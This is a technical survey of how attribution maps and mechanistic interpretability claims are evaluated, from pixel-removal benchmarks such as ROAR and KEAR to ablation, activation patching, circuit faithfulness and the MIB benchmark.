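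The data processing inequality allows this because it concerns all the information that a reader with unlimited ability could extract, whereas ROAR uses only which pixels in a map are above a cut-off. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) illustrates the distinction with an encrypted message containing an opponent's plans, which is useless to someone who can't decrypt it. Decrypting it creates usable information without adding new information about the plans. *Data Checklist* (2024) makes the same point about processing the inputs to a classifier.

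Song and colleagues acknowledge part of this limit, noting that their theorem doesn't establish whether the altered image made with a blurred map reveals less about the network than the one made with the sharp map. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that blurring loses any information, because a Gaussian filter can usually be undone with exact numbers.

Some evidence suggests that attribution maps contain noise worth removing. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced much of the fine-grained variation in input gradients to max-pooling. A max-pooling layer passes on only the largest value in each small group, so the gradient flows back only to that value's position. This produces a checkerboard pattern, which also appears in untrained networks and so doesn't depend on what a network has learned.

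When Muzellec and colleagues filtered the fine-grained variation out of the gradient, it predicted the network's response to small input changes almost as well as before. With ResNet-50, the filtering also raised the insertion score minus the deletion score from 0.18 to 0.28 for input gradients and from 0.23 to 0.37 for SmoothGrad. That improvement is weaker evidence because they chose the amount of filtering to maximise this score, although they used separate images for the final test. The filtering hardly changed another measure, which compares attributions with the effects of removing random sets of pixels.

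A blurred map might therefore score better because it ranks the pixels more accurately, because it makes larger holes, or both. An experimenter could separate these effects by moving the same holes to random positions. If the blurred map did much better than its displaced copies, the location of the holes would matter as well as their shape. Song and colleagues don't make this comparison.

They caution that a better ROAR ranking "is not, by itself, evidence" that a map carries more information about the network. They don't want to discourage people from using ROAR or ROAD, but recommend reporting the total variation of the masks alongside the scores. Their experiments used accuracy as a stand-in for mutual information, which they didn't estimate. Their evidence comes from images, and they say the bias may look different for text and graphs.

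### Finding what the data contain or what the network uses

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, make a more basic objection. A map gets a good ROAR score only if removing its top-ranked features leaves too little information for any new network to learn the task. The map must therefore identify every feature relevant to the task, and which features are relevant depends on the data, but an attribution method is supposed to identify the features that one particular network uses.

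A network might recognise kingfishers only by their beaks, although their plumage would work just as well. A correct map highlights the beak. ROAR removes it, the new network learns to use the plumage, and accuracy stays high. The map gets a bad score because the original network did not use the plumage.

Cai and colleagues focus on one source of leftover information, which they call the sign issue. A feature gets a negative attribution when it counts against the predicted class. ROAR removes pixels from the highest attribution to the lowest, so strongly negative pixels remain until the end, although they may be very informative.

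Suppose a dataset has 100 photographs of kingfishers and 100 of herons, with a river in 60 of the kingfisher photographs and 90 of the heron photographs. A network treats the river as evidence for "heron". The attribution method gives the river a positive number in the heron photographs, so ROAR removes it there, but a negative number in the kingfisher photographs, so ROAR leaves it. After the removal, rivers appear only in the kingfisher photographs.

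Before the removal, someone who could see only whether a photograph had a river would guess "heron" if it did and "kingfisher" if it didn't, and would be right 65% of the time. Afterwards, they would reverse those guesses and be right 80% of the time. ROAR has therefore made the river a better clue to the label, raising the mutual information between them from 0.09 to 0.40 bits.

Cai and colleagues offer a proof that features shared between classes become more informative in this way. The proof relies on an approximation that works best when there are many classes, and with two classes the effect can reverse. For example, if the river were in 10 kingfisher and 95 heron photographs, removing it from the heron photographs would lower the accuracy of the best guess from 92.5% to 55%.

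A correct map can even have negative numbers on the bird itself. Suppose that without a visible beak, the logits are 2 for "kingfisher" and 1 for "heron", which gives a 73% probability of "kingfisher". The beak adds 0.5 to the kingfisher logit and 1 to the heron logit. It is evidence for a kingfisher but stronger evidence for a heron, so the probability of "kingfisher" falls to 62%. The beak's number is therefore negative in a correct map of the probability and positive in a correct map of the kingfisher logit.

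A simple remedy is to ignore the signs and rank pixels by the size of their attributions. Squaring the attributions gives the same ranking, which fits the small gains Hooker and colleagues got from it. Redundant features still distort the score, because the retrained network can learn to use features that the original ignored. The signs also can't explain most of the blurring results, since Song and colleagues mainly used squared maps.

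### Keeping the top-ranked pixels

Cai and colleagues prefer to reverse the test by keeping the top-ranked pixels and removing the rest, so that a high accuracy is good. A map then has to find features that are sufficient for the task, but not every such feature. They compare three versions:

- KEAR (keep and retrain) trains a new network from scratch on the reduced images.
- KAFT (keep and fine-tune) starts from the original network and trains it briefly on a fifth of the reduced training images.
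- KAFT-C fine-tunes only the classification head and leaves the earlier layers as they were. It uses a tenth of the training images and a tenth of the training time, which makes it about 100 times faster than KEAR.

The table shows accuracies with 90% of the pixels removed, taken from the extended version of the paper (2025), for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Lower accuracy is better for ROAR, and higher is better for the other tests.

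| Dataset and test | Random pixels | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ROAR | 78.6% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 97.0% |
| MNIST, KEAR | 78.6% | 94.4% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, KAFT | 56.0% | 87.6% | 94.8% | 99.0% |
| MNIST, KAFT-C | 32.9% | 59.2% | 74.2% | 96.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ROAR | 63.3% | 74.1% | 84.2% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-10, KEAR | 63.3% | 72.6% | 83.5% | 83.9% |
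| CIFAR-10, KAFT | 42.2% | 46.4% | 62.5% | 70.0% |
| CIFAR-10, KAFT-C | 19.1% | 19.8% | 23.9% | 31.6% |

All three attribution methods do worse than random under ROAR but better than random under the other tests. In those other tests, Integrated Gradients always comes first, although its lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 under KEAR is within the margin of error. The methods also rank in the same order on a third dataset, STL-10.

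Cai and colleagues had expected this order on theoretical grounds and treat the match as support for their tests. But researchers use a benchmark to find out which method is best, so agreement with a prior belief is limited evidence that the benchmark works. Integrated Gradients may also have an advantage because its baseline is the same value that replaces the removed pixels. Cai and colleagues consider this a proper match between the method and the test.

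With 90% of the pixels removed, ROAR keeps the lowest-ranked tenth and KEAR keeps the highest-ranked tenth. For SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10, networks retrained on the lowest-ranked tenth reached 84.2% accuracy, and those retrained on the highest-ranked tenth reached 83.5%. For Integrated Gradients on MNIST, the accuracies were 97.0% and 99.0%. These results support the argument that strongly negative pixels are informative. They also mean that a high KEAR score doesn't show that the top of the ranking is more useful than the bottom.

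Leakage through the mask could contribute to the high scores at both ends. In a test that keeps the top-ranked pixels, a leak makes a map look better instead of worse. Rong and colleagues found that a network could reach almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the masks alone, and KEAR also fills removed pixels with a fixed value. Cai and colleagues avoid more realistic replacements because attribution numbers depend on a baseline, and they think filling removed pixels with a value other than that baseline would bias the test.

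Hooker and colleagues tried keeping the top-ranked pixels and retraining, but called this test "a poor discriminator" because the methods all scored much alike. Cai and colleagues reply that ROAR seemed to separate the methods better partly because the comparison mixed signed maps with squared ones. The squared maps avoided the sign issue, so they did much better under ROAR.

For ImageNet, Cai and colleagues combined KAFT-C with a test that removes the pixels with the largest attributions by absolute value and again updates only the head. They measured the area between the two accuracy curves, where a larger area is better. With ResNet-50, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 and input gradients scored 2.8. With Swin, a vision transformer, Integrated Gradients scored 3.3, and its curves were almost indistinguishable from those for random removal.

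They suggest that interactions between features may be partly responsible. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at the point (1, 1), Integrated Gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns zero to both inputs, because the output is 0 everywhere on the straight line between the two points. But removing either input alone changes the output from 0 to 1.

A version of Integrated Gradients that adds noise to the points along the line scored 30.1 on both networks. This kind of smoothing runs the network on additional inputs, which blurring a finished map does not. It can therefore add information about the network, so the argument from the data processing inequality doesn't apply.

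### Whether updating only the final layer tests the internals

In ROAR, the original network affects the score only through the rankings. In KAFT-C, the original network's hidden layers also process the reduced images, so the score depends on them directly. Cai and colleagues argue that this keeps the test focused on the original network's behaviour, since a good map should preserve the features that those layers extract.

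KAFT-C can even give the same map different scores on two functionally equivalent networks. Suppose one network has a hidden unit that responds to rivers, but its final layer gives that unit a weight of zero. Another network is identical except that it lacks the unit. The two networks always give the same answers because the unit has no effect on the output. But when the experimenter fine-tunes the final layer, the unit may receive a useful weight. A map that wrongly highlights the river could then score well on the first network and badly on the second.

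In this example, the test detects a real internal difference but rewards a false explanation. KAFT-C measures what a newly fitted final layer can extract from the hidden activations, while an attribution map is supposed to reflect how the original final layer used them. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the general point that the usable information in a representation also depends on the predictor used to extract it.

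A high KAFT-C score is therefore evidence that the kept pixels preserve something useful in the original network's hidden layers. It doesn't show which units the network used or what they computed, because the experimenter doesn't switch off or change any hidden unit to see what happens.

Freezing the hidden layers also brings back some of the distribution shift that retraining was meant to remove. On intact CIFAR-10 images, the network was 94.4% accurate. With the top tenth of pixels from Integrated Gradients, accuracy was 83.9% after full retraining but only 31.6% when Cai and colleagues updated just the head. Removing the 90% of pixels with the largest attribution values left accuracy at 19.7%, about the same as the 19.1% for random pixels. With that many pixels removed, the frozen layers may be too disrupted for the test to show whether the attribution map had found the pixels that mattered.

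## What a good score does support

If an experimenter has compared an attribution map's ranking with suitable random rankings and tried more than one replacement value, a good score is strong evidence that the output depends on the top-ranked parts of the input. This supports claim 1, and Basu and Chakraborty likewise defend ICE as a test of behaviour. The evidence can also rule out accounts of the mechanism that imply different behaviour.

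### Ruling out a mechanism

Suppose someone proposes that a network recognises kingfishers only by their beaks. If covering the beak leaves the score for "kingfisher" unchanged, the proposal is wrong, and we can tell without looking inside the network. A large drop in the score can also refute a proposal. If covering the river sharply lowers the score, but covering similar regions elsewhere in the background does not, the network doesn't rely only on the bird.

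The word-swapping experiments by Mudrakarta and colleagues refuted a mechanism in this way. A network that called some bricks "very" symmetrical gave the same answer without the word "symmetrical" in its input, so it didn't need to read that word and compare the two sides of the building. This result bears on claim 4, although it rules out only one of many possible algorithms.

An unchanged output is weaker evidence when the input contains redundant cues, as in the film review with both "superb" and "excellent". If deleting "superb" leaves the output unchanged, the network doesn't need the word, but it may still use it. To find out, the experimenter has to delete "excellent" first and then see whether deleting "superb" changes the output. Similarly, a network with separate detectors for beaks and plumage may recognise the kingfisher by either.

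Interactions between inputs can also make an input look too important when it is removed alone. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the function x₁ × x₂ × x₃ with inputs of 2, 3 and 4. Setting any one input to zero lowers the output from 24 to 0, so the three drops add up to 72.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that changing features one at a time misses such interactions. Shapley values, the averages over combinations that SHAP estimates, account for them. For the product above, each input gets 8. In the review, "superb" and "excellent" each get half of the drop from deleting both. However, 20 words have more than a million combinations, so calculating exact values quickly becomes impractical. An experimenter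 who suspects that two words can substitute for each other can delete words in pairs instead, which takes far less computation because 20 words form only 190 pairs.

### Removal as an experiment on the network

A removal test changes a possible cause and records the effect on the network's output. Some methods that examine a network's internals don't do this. For example, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to detect a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from the network's activations. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about tense. But *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network may ignore that information. Changing the verb and running the network again is a better way to find out whether tense affects the output.

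Removal tests are also practical for large models. Leave-one-out, the calculation behind occlusion, takes one run for each part of the input plus one for the intact input, so removing each word of a 500-word text in turn takes 501 runs. Scoring an existing ranking by removing parts in 20 steps takes 21. The number of runs doesn't depend on the size of the model. Switching off each neuron separately takes a run for every neuron, and a language model with billions of parameters has hundreds of thousands of them.

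This advantage applies to scoring an existing ranking. Finding a good one can still take a lot of computation, which Zhang and colleagues describe as an obstacle to applying attribution methods of all kinds to large models.

A good score on one removal test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. You et al. compared two versions of LRP on BERT models that classify film reviews. When the network multiplies two activations together, AttnLRP divides the credit between them. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as fixed and passes all the credit through the values they multiply. AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion, but CP-LRP's attributions correlated more closely with leave-one-out results. Deletion removes parts cumulatively, while leave-one-out removes one part at a time and keeps the rest, so the two tests measure different aspects of the model's behaviour.

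### From inputs to internal parts

The best argument that a good score also supports claims about a network's internals is that researchers study inputs and internals with the same operations. Zhang and colleagues argue that attribution methods use the same operations whether they assign credit for an output to parts of the input, training examples, or internal parts of the network. The table shows some of the methods they compare.

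| Operation | Parts of the input | Training examples | Internal parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove or change one thing | Occlusion | Leave-one-out retraining | Activation patching |
| Average over combinations | SHAP | Data Shapley | Neuron Shapley |
| Use gradients | Input gradients | Influence functions | Attribution patching |
| Fit a linear model | LIME | Datamodels | COAR |

Activation patching replaces an internal value with the value it took on another input, and attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of doing so. Researchers can evaluate all three kinds of attribution by removing whatever received a high score and checking whether performance falls.

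If a gradient-based method predicts the effects of removing pixels well in many networks, there is some reason to expect it to predict the effects of removing neurons too. But this inference also depends on the output responding to changes in neurons in much the same way as it responds to changes in pixels.

The premise can fail even in a tiny network. Suppose one unit computes x, another computes 0.9x, and the network outputs the larger of the two. When x is 10, the units have values of 10 and 9, and the output is 10. A common shortcut for estimating the effect of removing something is to multiply its value by its gradient. For the input, this gives 10 × 1 = 10, which is correct because setting x to 0 lowers the output from 10 to 0. The estimate for the first unit is also 10, but switching that unit off lowers the output by only 1, because the network then outputs the second unit's value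 of 9, so the estimate is ten times too high.

Earlier work had shown that eight feature attribution methods all approximate a model's behaviour near a given input. Zhang and colleagues extend this idea to internal parts, but only as a hypothesis. They also expect different kinds of attribution to reveal different things. For instance, feature attribution might not show that a model relies on sensitive information, while component attribution might find neurons that encode a biased pattern.

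A good score on an input-removal benchmark is therefore a reason to try the method inside the network, where experimenters can check its estimates by changing the internal parts. If the method passes this check, the result supports claim 3 but doesn't identify the network's algorithm.

### Defining faithfulness by interventions

Madsen and colleagues, who work at the AI company Guide Labs, propose a definition of faithfulness that covers both inputs and internal parts. An attribution is faithful with respect to a chosen set of interventions if it meets two conditions:

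- Agreement: the attribution numbers predict the effects of the interventions to within a chosen tolerance.
- Validity: the model's training has prepared it for the altered inputs or internal states that the interventions produce.

They write the first condition as

|Δℓ − Δ̂ℓ| ≤ ξ

where Δℓ is the observed change in the logit, Δ̂ℓ is the change that the attribution predicts, and ξ is the tolerance. Infidelity measures a similar gap. The second condition addresses distribution shift. Which of the four claims a faithful attribution supports depends on the interventions. If they change only the input, the attribution is behaviourally faithful at most.

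Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to meet these conditions. It was trained to fill in masked tokens, so unlike models trained only to predict the next token, it has learned to treat a mask as a missing word. The objection that training on masked text changes the network under study doesn't apply to Steerling-8B, because people use the same network that was trained this way.

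Masks that the model saw in training satisfy the validity condition for removing words, but they don't ensure that a word's estimated importance matches the effect of masking it. Madsen and colleagues define a word's importance as the change in the logit when a mask replaces it, but they estimate importance with Integrated Gradients, using the mask as the baseline. In the calculator example, Integrated Gradients gave 28 to each factor of 7 × 8, but setting either factor to zero lowers the product by 56. Integrated Gradients also runs the model on blends of a word and a mask, although in training each token was either masked or intact.

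None of the paper's four interpretability metrics measures how well the input scores predict the effect of masking. The input attributions are a well-motivated attempt at claims 1 and 2, but we still need to test whether they agree with that effect. For single words, computing the defined difference directly would give exact agreement and take one extra run per word.

The model's other attributions reach further inside. Just before the output, a "concept module" splits the model's internal state into contributions from more than 33,000 named concepts, about three times as many unnamed ones that the model learns for itself, and a remainder. The logit for any word is then a simple sum:

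logit = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

If a concept contributes 0.5 to a logit, deleting its term lowers the logit by exactly 0.5. This establishes claim 3 for the final step of the computation, where the algorithm is known to be addition. This result doesn't explain how the earlier layers determine which concepts are present. Madsen and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns specific attributions and is not "total mechanistic transparency".

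Before the model's final training to follow instructions, its concept module accounted for 87.6% of the total size of the contributions to its predictions. That figure includes the unnamed concepts, so it overstates how much of the output people can interpret.

The experiments with this model also show that validity matters for internal interventions. After the main training, Madsen and colleagues tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its hidden layers. This worked poorly for rarer concepts, and about a third never became active at any steering strength. They attributed this to the lack of similar interventions in training.

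A controlled comparison partly supports this explanation. Further training without steering practice raised the average score for the target concept's presence in the text from 1.07 to 1.21 on a scale from 0 to 2, and adding practice raised it only to 1.24. Practice had a larger effect on the quality of the steered text, which scored 0.99 without it and 1.14 with it.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

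Claim 2 is about how the output responds to changes, and an attribution can be right about removal but useless for predicting the effect of smaller changes. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a strong result of this kind for methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the attribution numbers add up to the difference between the output for the input and the average output for the baseline.
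- Linearity: if a model just adds up separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the number it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. Suppose a loan applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher value for some feature would raise or lower the model's output, and has only the attribution numbers to go on. For any rule that turns these numbers into an answer, the theorem gives

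specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here a rule's specificity is its lowest probability of answering "raise" across all models whose output rises, and its sensitivity is its lowest probability of answering "lower" across all models whose output falls. Flipping a coin gives one half for each, and always answering "raise" gives a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. No rule based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination than guessing.

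The theorem requires a baseline that includes values outside the small range the question is about, as a black image or a set of training data usually does. It also requires a set of possible models varied enough to combine the behaviours in question inside that range with straight-line behaviour outside it. Reasonably large ReLU networks meet the second requirement, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

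An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. The feature's baseline is 0 and its actual value is 10. As the feature increases from 0 to 9, model A's output falls steadily from 0 to −1. It then rises by 1 per unit, so it is back at 0 when the feature reaches 10. Model B's output is always the negative of A's. Both models output 0 at the baseline and at the actual value, so completeness requires both attributions to be 0. But increasing the feature from 10 to 11 raises A's output by 1 and lowers B's by 1.

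The size of the attribution doesn't help answer this question either. If both models had an output of −5 at the baseline, with a straight line from there to the same values at 9, both attributions would be 5, but neither model's behavior between 9 and 11 would change.

In the original example, replacing 10 with the baseline value of 0 changes neither output, so an attribution of 0 is still correct about removal, and a removal benchmark should reward it. A good score therefore supports claim 2 only for changes like the ones the benchmark made. This also applies to Steerling-8B, because the theorem doesn't depend on whether the baseline is familiar. Its scores could be accurate about masking a word but misleading about replacing it with a similar one.

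The theorem concerns guarantees across all the models in a class, but training might favour models whose attributions are more informative. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. The tasks included telling whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler local methods, such as input gradients, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

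The image experiments tested individual pixels, which usually have little effect on their own. Their results therefore don't contradict good deletion scores, which come from removing many pixels. The theorem also allows attribution methods to succeed on particular networks. Mudrakarta and colleagues, for example, could be confident in the word changes they found with Integrated Gradients because they ran the network on the altered questions.

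Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. For example, someone might ask whether a 5% change in the pixel values of a ten-pixel watermark can change the model's output by more than 1%. For models whose output can't change faster than their inputs, they calculate that roughly 20,000 runs would detect this sensitivity over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works best for narrow questions.

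This advice favours removal benchmarks, because running a network on a reduced input queries it directly. The recorded drop is a fact about the network's behaviour even if the attribution method used to choose what to remove comes with no guarantee.

### Testing internal pathways through a map of the input

In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021) used removal benchmarks to support a claim about a network's internals. They wanted to identify the pathway of neurons responsible for a network's response to a particular image. Earlier researchers had looked for the smallest set of neurons that preserves the response when all the others are turned off.

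Khakzar and colleagues showed that this approach can select neurons that were inactive when the full network processed the image. Switching off some neurons changes the input to later ones and can activate them. In their demonstration, a version of the procedure designed to find such neurons kept 10% of the network's neurons, and about 69% of those had originally been inactive.

Their own method works as follows:

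1. Estimate each neuron's contribution to the output, either by multiplying its activation by its gradient or by using Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero activation.
2. Keep the neurons with the largest contributions. These form the pathway.
3. Freeze all the other neurons at the values they took on the original image.
4. Calculate the input gradient through the pathway alone. The result is an attribution map, which they call the pathway gradient.

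Khakzar and colleagues tested these maps by removing the least relevant pixels first, by running ROAR, and by checking whether the maps changed when they randomised the network's weights. In the removal tests, the maps did considerably better than maps made by applying the same contribution formulas directly to pixels. On ROAR, the maps matched Grad-CAM. The researchers concluded that these results also validated the pathways, in the sense that the selected neurons correspond to critical input features.

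The removal tests examined how the maps rank pixels, so the results support claim 1. They extend to the pathways only if a wrong pathway would not produce an equally good map, which is not always true. Suppose a network outputs 10h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = 2x₁ + x₂ and h₂ = 3x₁ + x₂. When both inputs are 1, h₁ is 3, h₂ is 4 and the output is 34. A pathway containing only h₁ gives the map (20, 10), and a pathway containing only h₂ gives (3, 1). Both maps rank x₁ first, so they score the same on any benchmark that uses only the ranking. But switching off h₁ lowers the output to 4, while switching off h₂ lowers it only to 30.

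The best ROAR scores came from smoothed versions of the pathway maps, and Khakzar and colleagues suspected that smoothness had helped Grad-CAM too. Smoothing a finished map doesn't change the pathway, so this improvement can't be evidence of a better pathway.

Khakzar and colleagues also examined the pathways more directly, by restricting the network to a pathway and generating an image that maximised its response. For a photograph of figs, a pathway containing only 2% of the neurons produced an image with recognisable figs, while most pathways from the older approach produced something like noise. This is only an illustration, but it concerns the selected neurons themselves.

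To test claim 3, they could have switched off the pathway and compared the drop in output with the drop from switching off equally many other active neurons in the same layers. They could also have kept the pathway and set all the other neurons to their values from different images, to see whether the pathway could sustain the response. Freezing the other neurons at their original values, as in step 3, can't test this because the output for the original image then stays the same no matter which neurons are in the pathway.

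In *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) also derived maps from a network's internal operations and tested them mainly at the input. For each image, they treated the network as a linear operation and traced a class score back through it. In networks of ReLU and max-pooling layers, an exact trace is the same as the input gradient, so they softened the layers' on-or-off switching during the backward trace, without changing how the network computes its output.

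Replacing gradients with these traces improved the results in 46 of 60 comparisons on measures of faithfulness, stability and localisation. Softening may better describe the network's average behaviour on similar images, which is the reason Satkiewicz and colleagues give for it. But for the two networks with ReLU and max-pooling layers, the improvements came from maps that follow the network's actual steps less exactly.

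## Removing and replacing parts inside the network

No removal score can distinguish networks A and B on non-negative inputs, but a test of their internal units can. At the input (3, 1), switching off the unit that computes a difference leaves A's output at 3 and lowers B's to 1.

This test is an ablation, which switches off or overwrites an internal part of a network to see what changes. The result for B supports claim 3, that this unit causes part of the answer on this input. It doesn't establish claim 4, because a unit that computed something else could also have supplied the missing 2.

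### What to put in place of an activation

An ablated unit needs a replacement value, just as a removed pixel does. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, review the main options:

- Zero ablation sets the activation to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of reference inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value it took on another input. Activation patching is the same operation, and people tend to use that name when they have chosen the other input to differ in one particular respect.

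The table shows the results of applying all three to the difference units of A and B on input (3, 1). The reference inputs for the mean are (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the resampled value comes from (1, 3).

| Replacement | A's unit | A's output | B's unit | B's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Value from (1, 3) | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |

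A and B give different outputs under every replacement, but the conclusion about A depends on which replacement the experimenter picks. At (3, 1), zero ablation makes A's unit look irrelevant, while patching in the unit's value from (1, 3) raises the output by 2. Both results are correct, because the unit contributes nothing at (3, 1) but A would still add whatever value the unit had.

Zero is an arbitrary value for many units, and setting them to zero can push a network's activations far from their normal range. Mean and resample ablation keep activations closer to that range, but they also preserve any information that is the same in all the reference inputs. If a name should come next in every reference sentence, a part that signals "a name comes next" still does so after the ablation. The test then covers only how the network chooses between names.

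An experimenter can also patch in the opposite direction by running the network on an altered input and restoring one activation from the original run. If the original answer returns, restoring that activation was enough to bring it back, given everything else in the altered run.

### Estimating many patches from one gradient

Activation patching takes a separate run for every part, which is slow in a large model. Attribution patching estimates the effects instead. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the true effect of a patch and its estimate as

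Δ = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Δ̂ = ∇ₐM · δ

Here a is the part's activation, δ is the change the patch makes to it, and M is the output the experimenter measures, such as the difference between two logits. A single backward pass computes ∇ₐM, the gradient of M with respect to a, for every part of the network.

For B's difference unit, the gradient is 1 and the patch from (1, 3) changes the activation by −2, so the estimate is −2. This is exact because B adds the unit's value to the output. The estimate can be wrong when the output doesn't change linearly with the activation. A common refinement, borrowed from Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the two inputs or activations.

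### A circuit for choosing a name

Most language models would complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2023) worked out by hand how GPT-2 small does this task, called indirect object identification. The circuit it describes is the most studied in a language model, and contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, the units that move information between words. Some of these heads detect that "John" appears twice, some reduce the attention paid to "John", and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

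Wang and colleagues judged the circuit by three criteria. Let F be the average logit of the correct name minus that of the other name, M the full network, and C the network with everything outside the circuit ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it does the task as well as the full network. They measured the circuit's logit difference, F(C), as a share of the full network's, F(M), using mean ablation over sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". The circuit's share was 87%. This test is the internal counterpart of the sufficiency test for words.

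Completeness requires the circuit to contain everything that matters. Ablating any subset K of the circuit's parts should affect the circuit and the full network alike, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small.

Minimality requires every part to earn its place. For each part v, there should be some subset K of the other parts such that ablating v makes a large difference once K is gone:

|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

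A small network that outputs the larger of x and 0.9x shows why faithfulness isn't enough. When x is 10, its two units have values of 10 and 9. A circuit with only the first unit outputs 10 and is perfectly faithful. But after that unit is ablated, the circuit outputs 0 and the full network outputs 9, so the circuit is incomplete. Adding the second unit makes the circuit complete. The second unit also passes the minimality test, because ablating it after the first lowers the output from 9 to 0.

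Without a minimality requirement, the best circuit would always be the entire network, which is faithful and complete by definition. Completeness is harder to check, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues ran a targeted search and found subsets whose removal made the circuit and the full network behave differently, so they presented the circuit as an incomplete account.

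### Testing what a part represents

Ablation can show that a part matters without showing what it represents. An interchange intervention tests a specific proposal about what the part represents. The experimenter writes down an algorithm the network might follow and matches one of its variables to an internal part. The experimenter then runs both on one input, but replaces the values of the variable and the part with those they take on another input. If the proposal is right, the algorithm and the network should give the same output.

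One algorithm for finding the larger number is to take x₁ and add any excess of x₂ over x₁. On the input (1, 3), the excess is 2. If the experimenter runs the algorithm on (3, 1) but fixes the excess at 2, it returns 5. Network A also returns 5 on (3, 1) when its difference unit is set to its value from (1, 3). The same test would refute the claim that network B uses this algorithm with its difference unit as the excess, because B returns 1.

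Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, explain the method with an example from arithmetic. Someone proposes that a language model adds two-digit numbers by carrying the one, and that certain features of its activations hold the carry. The test has these steps:

1. Run the algorithm on 17 + 25, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. The answer is 42.
2. Run it again, but take the carry from 30 + 47, where there is none. The answer is now 32.
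3. Run the language model on 17 + 25, but give the chosen features the values they take on 30 + 47.
4. Check whether the model answers 32.

The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of input pairs on which the two answers match. An ordinary ablation would only show whether the model still gets 42. The interchange tests whether the model gives a particular wrong answer, which few rival accounts of the features would also predict. A high accuracy therefore supports claim 4 for the carry, but not for the steps by which the model works out the carry or uses the other digits.

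Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, instead tests a proposal by replacing activations in ways that shouldn't matter if the proposal is right. If some features hold only the carry, the experimenter can give them the values they have for 38 + 46, which also has a carry, and the model should still answer 42. Parts that are irrelevant under the proposal can take their values from any input. The experimenter makes many such replacements together and measures how much of the model's performance remains.

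An overly cautious proposal can pass this test because it leaves little to replace. For example, if the proposal is that the features depend on every digit of both numbers, almost no other input counts as equivalent. The full method also treats every path from input to output separately. Because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, Miller and colleagues consider the method impractical in many cases.

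### A benchmark for locating circuits

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, or MIB, compares methods for finding circuits and variables by testing them on the same tasks and models. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and school science questions at two levels of difficulty. For each model, Mueller and colleagues mostly analysed only the tasks it performed well on.

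In the circuit track, a method scores the network's parts or the connections between them. The experimenter keeps the top-scoring ones, patches all the others with values from a paired input that has a different answer, and calculates

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

where m is a logit difference, C is the circuit, N is the full network, and ∅ is the network with every part patched. This has the same form as the normalised score retention in ICE, with internal parts in place of words.

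The experimenter repeats this for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the connections and plots f against size. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and the line f = 1, so 0 is best. CPR is suited to finding parts that help with the task, while CMD is suited to explaining what the model does, including anything that makes it worse at the task.

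The table shows some CMD scores. Information flow routes is a method that compares the vectors that parts write and read, without intervening.

| Method | GPT-2, names | Llama, names | Llama, arithmetic | Llama, easy science | Llama, hard science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Information flow routes | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Attribution patching, whole parts | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
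| Attribution patching, connections | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| The same with Integrated Gradients | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

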